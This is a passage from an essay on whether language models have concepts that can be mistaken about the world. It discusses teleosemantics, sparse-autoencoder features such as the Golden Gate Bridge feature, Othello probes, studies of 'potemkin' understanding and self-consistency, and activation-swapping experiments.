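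Some philosophers would rather give up the demand for reference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models give us reason to take inferentialism more seriously. Inferentialism explains meaning through inference, rather than by treating language as a mirror of the world. Inferentialists still have to explain how a fact can count against a claim. They usually do so by including in a concept's role the moves from seeing something to saying something, and from saying something to acting. Philosophers call such a role "long-armed". Tom's concept of a fish had a long-armed role, since he applied it to a skeleton in front of him. A text-only network's role is short-armed, although a camera or a robot's sensors could lengthen it.

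### Clashing with concepts and clashing with facts

A short-armed role does make one sort of mistake possible. Suppose a system accepts that whales are fish, that whales suckle their young and that no fish suckles its young. No interpretation makes all three claims true, so we know the system has made a mistake without looking at a whale. But we can't tell from the inconsistency alone which claim to drop. If the system denied that whales suckle their young, it would be consistent, but it would wrongly believe both that whales are fish and that they don't suckle their young.

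The nineteenth-century astronomers who believed in Vulcan, a planet between Mercury and the Sun, had a consistent concept but were still wrong. Vulcan's gravity would have explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The concept fitted well with Newton's physics and had a rich role, since it implied that Vulcan had a certain mass and would sometimes cross the face of the Sun as a small dark spot. A few observers reported seeing it. But there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

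A language model trained only on the astronomy of the 1870s could learn all of that role. For the astronomers, the role was long-armed, because they used it to decide when and where to point a telescope, and they could then look and find nothing. The model would only read reports of those failed searches, alongside reports from people who thought they had seen the planet Vulcan. A historian who had never used a telescope would be in the same position, but she could still conclude that Vulcan did not exist if she treated the reports as evidence about the sky and not just as examples of what astronomers wrote.

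## Internal states that have the function of tracking things

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past. Most are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. We would naturally say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. This credits the frog with an internal state that stands for flies and can occur when there is no fly, but not with language or a concept of error. Several philosophers argue that language models have internal states of this kind. If they are right, something in a model could be wrong about the world even if the model meets none of Davidson's requirements.

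### The frog and the pellet

Imagine a cell in the frog's brain that fires whenever something small and dark flies past. Flies cause 95 of every 100 firings, and pellets cause the other five. We might say that the cell means "fly" because its firing carries information about flies, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined this relation strictly. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report his definition, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if, under suitable background conditions,

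$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

The cell fails this test for flies, because the probability of a fly given a firing is only 0.95. It passes for "a fly or a pellet", which has a probability of 1. If the cell means whatever it carries information about, then it means "fly or pellet", and the frog was right about the pellet. Anything else that set off the cell would also become part of its meaning, so the cell could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

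Some theorists require only that the state make $p$ more probable. By that standard, the cell carries information about flies, but also about pellets, dark specks and warm weather. We can't tell from correlation alone which of these the cell is supposed to detect.

*Teleosemantics* uses a state's history to explain what it is supposed to represent. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed at it. Similarly, on this view, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it errs when it fails to track it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Nicholas Shea's version of the theory to frogs. Dark specks trigger a frog's snap, but the habit persisted because the specks were usually flies, which fed the frogs. A frog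 that catches a speck with no food in it has therefore failed, however often this happens.

The main teleosemantic theories disagree about how a state's function determines what it represents. Ruth Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal does with the state. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the state represents food and is wrong when a pellet causes it. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system itself has the function of responding to, and concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her view, the frog's state was right about the pellet and would be wrong only if nothing small, dark and moving were there. On Dretske's early theory, a state represents what it carried information about by the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it, and it can go wrong afterwards.

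These theories all allow for error, but they can differ on whether a given case counts as an error. The same difference arises with language models, where text about a bridge corresponds to the speck and the bridge itself corresponds to the fly.

### From training to a state that can misfire

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, applied teleosemantics to language models. Their title adapts the name of Harnad's problem, in which symbols are connected only to other symbols. They argue that a model's internal states can be about things outside language, even if no one interprets them. They do not claim that models understand anything or have any conception of truth. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees with them that what matters is a direct connection to things in the world, not links between representations.

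The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write about a world they see and handle, so their text carries traces of it. This connects a model to the world only indirectly, but people can also think about things they know only indirectly. Most people, for example, know of enriched uranium only through what others have said, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Williams sees a significant hurdle, because we often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. The word "coconut" in a text is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer. This problem seems less serious for general facts,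 since what texts say about where coconuts grow does tend to vary with where they grow, wherever the writer is.

The second condition requires selection, and training is a form of selection. Each weight update favours whatever lowered the loss or raised the reward, so internal states that helped tend to persist. Training doesn't involve reproduction, but in theories such as Shea's, learning from feedback can establish a function just as natural selection can.

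The next question is what training selected the states for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are the broader goals it achieves by doing so. Although success at predicting the next token depends only on text, an ultimate function can depend on the world. Their clearest example comes from post-training, where people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the model's reward. States that help the model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry.

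Once a state has the function of tracking one kind of thing, it can misrepresent something else as that kind. Suppose a state helped a model answer questions about mammals correctly, and it became active for whales. A user then asks about whale sharks, which are fish. The word "whale" activates the state, and the model answers that whale sharks suckle their young. On this account, the state has misrepresented the whale shark, because its function is to track mammals and it became active in response to a fish.

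Frequent errors would not count against the account. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A chatbot that makes things up could likewise have states that are supposed to track the facts but often fail to.

In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a prompt could set up a temporary function. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour names with codes, the examples set a standard that depended on what the colours are like and that GPT-3's next answer could meet or fail to meet. This is harder to accept as selection, because the weights do not change and nothing persists after the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that treats learning from a prompt as equivalent to a kind of virtual training.

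The argument from post-training also has a gap. Post-training rewards whole answers, so the function of answering truthfully most clearly belongs to the model as a whole. To show that a particular state has the function of tracking mammals, we have to find that state and show that it contributed to the rewarded answers because it tracked mammals.

### Finding the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for an internal state with the function of tracking something is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Philosophers still discuss the experiment, though the model is now several generations old.

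Features are hard to find because a model needs more of them than it has neurons in a layer. According to a working hypothesis called superposition, which Beckmann and Queloz warn may turn out to be wrong, the network fits them in by letting them overlap. If the directions for two features are 80 degrees apart, activating one with a strength of 1 also produces a reading of about 0.17 (the cosine of 80 degrees) on the other. This does little harm if the two features are rarely active together. But a single neuron can then take part in hundreds of features, so researchers learn very little from watching it.

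A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to take the activations apart. They run the language model on many texts and record the activations at one layer. The autoencoder turns each recorded list $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. A typical version computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list, the $W$s and $b$s are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its training lowers the quantity

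$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity in the long list, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the activations into the long list, which has more than enough entries to hold them.

Suppose two entries, with values of 3 and 2, rebuild the activations with an error of 0.5, while 40 entries of 0.5 each rebuild them perfectly. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the first solution and 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 for the second, so the autoencoder learns to use the two entries. Each entry has its own direction in the model's activations, called a feature. Researchers then collect the texts that raise an entry most and work out what those texts have in common.

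Templeton and colleagues identified millions of features in this way, including one that responded to transport infrastructure such as trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. The team tested the bridge feature for *sensitivity*, meaning that it activates when the input concerns the bridge. It activated for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" as well as for the bridge's name. But a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would pass that test too. So they also tested for *specificity*, meaning that the feature activates most strongly only when the input concerns this bridge. It passed, although other bridges and San Francisco landmarks sometimes activated it weakly.

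Both tests measure correlation, and correlation alone could not make the frog wrong about anything. Beckmann and Queloz raise a similar doubt. Any network that compresses its data well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data, so a feature that correlates specifically with the bridge need not be about the bridge. They therefore also require that the feature cause the model's bridge-related behaviour and that the model's use of the feature explain the model's success.

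Templeton and colleagues tested for causation by steering. They fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and let the rest of the network run. Asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet would normally have said that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. The steered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. It also brought up the bridge in conversations about other subjects.

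### Whether the steered model made a mistake

Beckmann and Queloz connect this result with the requirement that a concept can be applied incorrectly. The steered model applied "Golden Gate Bridge" to itself, though it is not a bridge. If training gave the feature the function of representing the bridge, then its activity in response to a question about the model's body is an error. They conclude that the feature is comparable to a human concept in several respects.

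The researchers forced the feature on, however, which raises the question of whether the error was the model's own. An electrode in the visual part of a patient's brain can make her see a flash where there is none. The experience misrepresents what is in front of her, and it is hers even though the surgeon caused it. According to teleosemantics, a state misrepresents when it occurs without the thing it has the function of tracking, whatever caused it. We still would not say that the patient misjudged anything or that her eyesight is poor.

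So steering gives good evidence that the later layers use the feature, but much weaker evidence that the model makes mistakes with it, because steering bypasses the model's own way of activating the feature. A mistake made without steering would be better evidence. For example, the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is also a red suspension bridge, and tourists confuse pictures of it with pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose a photograph of the Lisbon bridge strongly activated the feature, the model answered "San Francisco" when asked where the bridge was, and turning the feature down corrected the answer. The model would then have misapplied the feature, and the feature would explain the mistake. The feature's weak responses to other bridges are not enough, since they may reflect only a resemblance.

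It is also unclear what the feature's activity represents. Beckmann and Queloz say that the strength of a feature for a particular thing, such as a bridge, is best understood as how much the input provides evidence for that thing or makes it salient. If so, the feature's activity means roughly "this concerns the Golden Gate Bridge", and the claim "I am the bridge" comes from what the later layers do with it. On this reading, the steered feature was wrong only until the model started to write about the bridge, because the text then did concern the bridge.

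### What later research has added

Researchers have since found features that respond to a surprisingly wide range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz describe one from 2025 that responds to eyes in several languages, to the colon in the face ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes when run. The colon depicts eyes in that face, so the feature seems to be working well when it responds to it. To judge this, we need some idea of the feature's function as well as a list of what triggers it.

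In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed graphs that trace, step by step, how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku lead from a particular input to an output. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model combined separately stored facts to answer questions. When writing poetry, it activated features for a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with that word. This evidence supports the teleosemantic case more than steering features to ten times their maximum does, because the graphs describe what features do at ordinary strengths.

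The criticism has mostly concerned the autoencoders. Researchers have found that autoencoder features sometimes fail to generalise beyond the data used to find them. A feature can also split into several narrower ones, or have some of its cases absorbed by another feature. For example, an autoencoder's general feature for bridges might not activate for the Golden Gate Bridge because a more specific feature activates instead. Researchers could then mistake a flaw in the autoencoder for a failure of the network to recognise a bridge.

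Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoders can also extract interpretable-looking features from networks with random weights. A random network has not been trained, so by teleosemantic standards nothing in it has a function. An intelligible list of the inputs that activate a feature is therefore not enough to show that the feature represents anything. This criticism is weaker against the bridge feature, which also passed a causal test. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers have proposed remedies for several of the problems.

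### Board positions in Othello

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues altered a more precise internal state. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. They did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, even though there were too many possible positions to memorise.

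The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a probe might compute the board from a list of moves in the activations, having learned the rules during its own training. To rule this out, the team edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which the model could not have seen in training.

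If the model's internal state represents a square as white when the disc there is black, the model may propose an illegal move. In a blog post published after the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière use board games to argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes give a state a function beyond language. Training selects states that track the board because tracking it helps to predict the next move, even without anyone rating the answers.

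However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite later evidence, from 2024, that the model relies on a collection of rules of thumb as well as its model of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues used an idea from the theory of formal languages to test how coherent such internal models are. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position allow the same continuations, so a model that tracks the position should treat them alike. It should also be able to distinguish lists that lead to different positions. Across games, navigation tasks and logic puzzles, they found that models could do well on existing tests while the coherence of their internal models varied.

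Othello is also limited as evidence because the list of moves and the rules completely determine the position, so someone could work it out without seeing a board. In contrast, no list of sentences about a bridge determines whether it is still standing. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. A state that tracks the board might therefore be tracking a complicated property of the text.

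### Two ways of reading the same experiments

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from different theories and argue that language models meet them all.

| Condition on an internal state | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes read Othello positions from activations |
| It helps to cause behaviour | Editing the positions changes the moves |
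| It takes part in familiar patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 judged whether an object counts as a mop much as people do, weighing its structure and use more than its maker's purpose |
| Its relations to other states mirror relations in the world | The colour and compass experiments of Abdou, Patel, Pavlick and their colleagues |
| It arose through a process of selection | Training |

They conclude that models represent the world. Having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have these.

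A survey like this is useful because its conclusion does not depend on any single theory. But the evidence comes from different states in different models. An Othello position, a colour word in BERT and GPT-4's answer about a mop each provide evidence that one or two of the conditions are met. A theorist who thinks representation requires several of the conditions together would want evidence that a single state meets them all.

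Williams is stricter about the fourth condition and follows Shea in requiring that a system exploit the match between its states and the world. A match can always be an accident. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would explain nothing about how frogs survive.

Williams divides exploitation into two parts. The first is that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations in question. Slight differences in colour between someone's neurons might mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in language models studied by Jack Merullo and colleagues. When a model was about to output "Poland", adding a certain list of numbers at certain layers changed the output to "Warsaw". Adding the same list also turned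 "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second part is that the system must succeed *because* its states match the world. Williams thinks the colour experiments don't show this. The relations among a model's colour words might match the relations among colours only because both match the way people use the words. If the model succeeds because it matches usage, its resemblance to the colours is a by-product. Williams draws on some of the same experiments as Goldstein and Levinstein, but they differ over whether finding a match is enough.

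### Text about bridges or bridges

In teleosemantic terms, the main objection to this approach is that pretraining selects internal states because they help predict text about bridges. Their function is therefore to track that text, and since a state can be wrong only about what it has the function of tracking, they cannot be wrong about bridges.

We can't say whether a match with the world explains a model's success until we know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard, and people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely continuation.

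One reply is that the purpose of a whole system does not settle what its parts represent. A frog's eyes exist because they helped earlier frogs reproduce, but they represent flies or specks, not offspring. Similarly, a network whose task is to predict text could have parts that track geography. Williams describes how a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

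Experimental evidence supports the idea that prediction can favour states of this kind. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on symbols randomly produced by the hidden states of artificial processes. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this striking evidence that networks can represent hidden structure behind their data.

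The reply establishes a possibility, but the comparison with the frog supports it less than it seems to. A frog's snap also depends on the image on its retina, which is closer to the snap in the causal chain than the fly is. The frog's state counts as tracking the fly rather than the image because the fly feeds the frog. In pretraining, the model's equivalent of food is a lower loss, which depends on the text. If the capital moved but the corpus stayed the same, as in the Australian example, the loss would not change, and every state in the network would be as useful as before. A teleosemanticist can answer that the capital helps explain why the state was useful, because it explains why the text is as it is. That is true, but the writers' beliefs, their habits and the words themselves also help explain it, and all of them are closer to the reduction in loss.

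For this reason, Williams thinks that the task of a model with only pretraining is to produce probable text, although it might still track the world while doing so. Post-training changes the task because raters penalise some answers for being false. This seems right, but the reward still depends on what the raters believe. Similarly, a zookeeper who gives a frog a worm whenever he thinks it has caught a fly will mostly reward it for catching flies, but he will also reward it for catching pellets that he mistakes for flies. Over time, the frog learns to catch both flies and things the keeper mistakes for flies. The disjunction problem arises again here, because the frog's state could represent either flies or the keeper's approval.

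Some kinds of training leave less room for this doubt. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images and language with actions. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effect on the things around it. A model trained only to predict images might represent nothing beyond patterns in pixels, so a camera would not be enough by itself. For the same reason, a text-only model doesn't gain new abilities to represent things merely because an engineer connects it to a robot's body.

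A reader of their post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. Defenders of teleosemantics can accept that such a controller represents temperature, in the same thin sense in which a frog represents flies. This makes the view consistent, but it also reduces what a sceptic has to concede. Someone who says that language models have nothing reality could refute probably did not mean to deny that they represent things in the sense that a thermostat does.

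One could also base a system's function on what people deploy it to do, rather than on its training history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot then has that function, even if its training rewarded only prediction. But a smoke alarm gets its function of detecting fires in the same way, and Haugeland would call the resulting aboutness derivative.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien. A state might track something in the world that helps with prediction or reward but matches no human concept. If the bridge feature were like this, it could still misfire, but we would need to know what it tracks to call a given response an error, and our word "bridge" might be a poor guide.

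Williams suggests an experiment that could show, in particular cases, whether a model's internal states have the function of tracking the text or the world. In many texts, "Australia" probably appears near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra", and "Nigeria" near "Lagos" more often than near "Abuja", even though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. The structure of the text therefore differs from the structure of the facts. Researchers could alter a model's activations to match one structure more closely, then the other, and see which change helps the model more. Help would mean better text prediction for a model with only pretraining, and more accurate answers for a post-trained model.

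Yida Chen and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two small language models. Pushing the activations away from the values that the probe associated with the city's real position made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them towards those values helped slightly. The models' internal representations of location evidently affect their answers. But neither model was trained on human preferences, so Williams argues that Chen and colleagues should have measured how well each predicted text, instead of how often it named the right country. They also never pushed the activations towards the pattern in which city names occur together, which might have mattered more.

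## Whether the same concept persists across wordings and tasks

Chen and colleagues altered a model's representation of a city's location and checked the effect on one answer, the name of the city's country. Someone who has the concept of Canberra can answer many other questions about it, such as whether it is on the coast, even when it is called "the Australian capital." A model might instead handle each question with a separate pattern learned from different kinds of text. A fact that refuted one answer would then have no bearing on the others, and it would be hard to say that the model had a single concept that the fact could refute.

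People who deny that models have concepts expect a model to use separate patterns, each tied to its own contexts. A model that defined a haiku perfectly and then couldn't recognise one would support this view. People who think models have concepts expect one structure that the model uses in many contexts. Their best evidence would be an experiment in which researchers replaced one internal state with another and the model's answers to many different questions changed to match.

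### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. When researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it said no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages.

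An exam covers a tiny fraction of what a student could be asked, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same error. A few well-chosen questions will therefore expose the mistake.

To state this precisely, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept give each relevant piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

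$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets them right but its interpretation differs from $f^*$ elsewhere. The exam is a valid test of models if they can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do, and Mancoridis and colleagues argue that nobody had checked this.

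"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature (such as slant rhyme), game theory and the psychology of bias (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The potemkin rate is how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly.

| Task | Average potemkin rate | Lowest and highest model |
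|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 and 0.66 |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 and 0.62 |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 0.29 and 0.52 |

The figure in the first row is double the models' error rate, because guessing would get half of those questions right and the team wanted 1 to mean "no better than guessing". The models got about 27 per cent of the classifications wrong. The team also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

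Some errors may have little to do with the concepts. For the biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority answer of three psychologists counted as correct. DeepSeek-R1 had a potemkin rate of 0.82 on those posts and 0.18 on game theory, where one can work out the answer. The writing task could require a literary example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", so a model might fail by overlooking one condition.

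The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers, but they support this with selected examples and did not give the tasks to people who could define the concepts. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students do pass exams by memorising definitions and types of problem without understanding them deeply. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee that a person understands the concept either. A person might also write a line and then notice that it doesn't rhyme, although they would usually fix it before showing it to anyone.

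The definition of understanding is also very strict, because $f$ must equal $f^*$ for every relevant piece of text. A poet who miscounted the syllables in one haiku because she was tired would not meet it.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept might apply one slightly wrong version of it everywhere, or it might have conflicting versions. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by having nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judge each one in a separate conversation. They scored the disagreements from 0 (none) to 1 (as many as guessing would produce).

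GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means they contradicted themselves in about 30 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03. Both reason at length before answering, which may have helped, although Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without doing so.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it had a potemkin rate of 0.47 on classification. It might have a stable but wrong concept, like the student who believes in 5-8-5 haikus. But the two results are not directly comparable, because a model can choose clear cases when it writes its own examples, whereas the Reddit posts were often unclear.

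In another test, the models wrote new questions about concepts from a standard benchmark and answered them. They then graded their own answers, along with versions in which they had deliberately introduced an error. o3-mini scored 0.66 on the same kind of scale, so a model that is coherent in one exercise can evidently be incoherent in another.

All these models are old, and nobody seems to have rerun the benchmark on newer ones. The closest thing to an update is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In each of twelve tests, a model named the concept behind a benchmark question, wrote something that depended on that concept, and then judged what it had written. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a football stadium as an example and listed attributes such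 as being clearly marked. When it was asked whether the example had all those attributes, its answer was no.

The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 trials. Because guessing succeeds more often in some tests than in others, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the observed rate of agreement $C$ for the rate $p$ expected by chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

Agreement is scored so that guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. A model that agrees with itself 80 per cent of the time in a yes-or-no test scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The models' average score was 0.89 when they wrote one valid example and judged it, and 0.60 when they listed several. When the task was to give a right answer with an incomplete explanation, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

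Newer models were not reliably better. When models had to write a right answer with a wrong explanation and then judge it, GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, so we can't distinguish its performance from guessing.

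GPT-4o was among the least coherent models in the 2025 study, but in this one it scored close to the maximum on several tests of examples and attributes. One reason may be that researchers chose the concepts in the earlier study, while here each model named its own. The second judgment can also depend on another concept. A model that misjudges whether an explanation of heart attacks is "incomplete" may be inconsistent in how it applies "incomplete" rather than "heart attack". Mancoridis and Hitzig also say they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

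They then compared these scores with a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, more consistent models reproduced more of the errors, even after adjustment for how well each model answered medical exam questions. They estimate that going from chance-level to perfect agreement roughly triples the odds of reproducing an error. This is the "consistency dilemma" of the title. However, the comparison rests on only ten models, and the link disappears within any one model, where the concepts applied most consistently were not the ones with the most mistakes.

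This result is a problem for engineers who want a model to check its own work, but it helps the case that a model can have a wrong concept. A model that makes the same mistake whenever a topic comes up is more likely to have a mistaken concept than one whose answers vary at random. But because the link holds only between models, the study does not show that consistent use of a particular concept led to the mistakes about it.

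### Concepts inferred from descriptions

These experiments all examine what models write. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines activations instead. The researchers asked base models, which have had no post-training, to supply the word that matches a description. The prompt listed some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. For "Earth's natural satellite", the model should produce "moon". The researchers used descriptions rather than words because a word such as "bat" is ambiguous, and because different descriptions can refer to the same thing.

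Most of the tests used 1,854 everyday objects. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, gave the right word for a description 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24. The results were similar when the team used three other sets of descriptions.

The team also tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a random letter or word, then asking about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As the team added correct examples about other objects, the model gave the right word more often. This is some evidence that the model was working out what the description meant and not just copying.

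To test whether the concepts stayed the same, the team recorded the activations at the final arrow for every object and calculated how similar each object was to every other. They repeated this with different worked examples in the prompt and compared the resulting tables of similarities. If the moon is closer to the sun than to a spoon after one set of examples, it should also be closer after another set. A score of 1 would mean all the pairs stayed in the same order of similarity. The table from a single example scored 0.80 against the table from 120 examples, and the table from 24 examples scored 0.97.

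Xu and colleagues call this structure context-independent, but the contexts were all lists of descriptions and words in the same format. The study varied which examples the model saw, not what it had to do, so it shows stability within one task. The method also compares relations among activations rather than the activations themselves. If a new prompt rotated the whole pattern, as Patel and Pavlick rotated the compass, the score could still be 1, even though a later layer looking for "moon" in the old direction would miss it. (A supplementary measure, which checks whether the differences between concepts point the same way, gave results in line with the main one.)

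The team ran the task on 67 models. Those that got more than 70 per cent of the words right had similar structures, while the weakest models differed from one another. The closer a model's structure was to that of Llama 3 70B, the better it did on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83). This fits the idea that models use the structure in many tasks. But larger models with more training data tend to have both the structure and higher scores, so the correlation doesn't prove that they do.

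The structure also matched human judgments fairly well. Its similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single vector. A simple rule based on the activations sorted objects into categories such as animals and food with 90.6 per cent accuracy. The model did worst where people relied on colour or texture, which is broadly consistent with the experiments on colour words.

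Xu and colleagues caution that models work token by token and may not draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text. The dictionary task could therefore reveal a stable structure for objects in a model that uses something else to answer a question about the moon.

### One internal state for many questions

Researchers can test whether the same concept persists across wordings and tasks by changing an internal state and seeing which answers change with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that the direction would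 reflect the model's general readiness to produce the token rather than the token's role in one sentence.

Their method can swap two of these directions. In a prompt about France, it measures how strongly the "France" and "China" directions are present, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The team made the same swap in prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's.

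If the model had one pattern for capitals and another for continents, there would be no reason for a single change to alter both answers correctly. The team also tested whether the "France" direction simply contains a little of "Paris" and a little of "Europe". They used questions with a hidden step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the spider and then works out how many legs it has.

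The model can also use the same state in more than one language. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the activations. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

But the swaps often failed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in these directions. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the team may have looked for them in the wrong place. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

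An experiment with eight passages of text shows more clearly that a model can use a state for some tasks but not others. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced its state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked questions about the language, the model identified it as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it, and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

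So the model uses one representation of the language to name it and reason about it, but something else keeps its own sentences in Spanish. The team found a similar split in how the model tracks line length. No count appeared in these directions while the model continued a text and broke the lines in the right places. A count did appear when the team asked how many characters a line had, and changing that count changed the answer.

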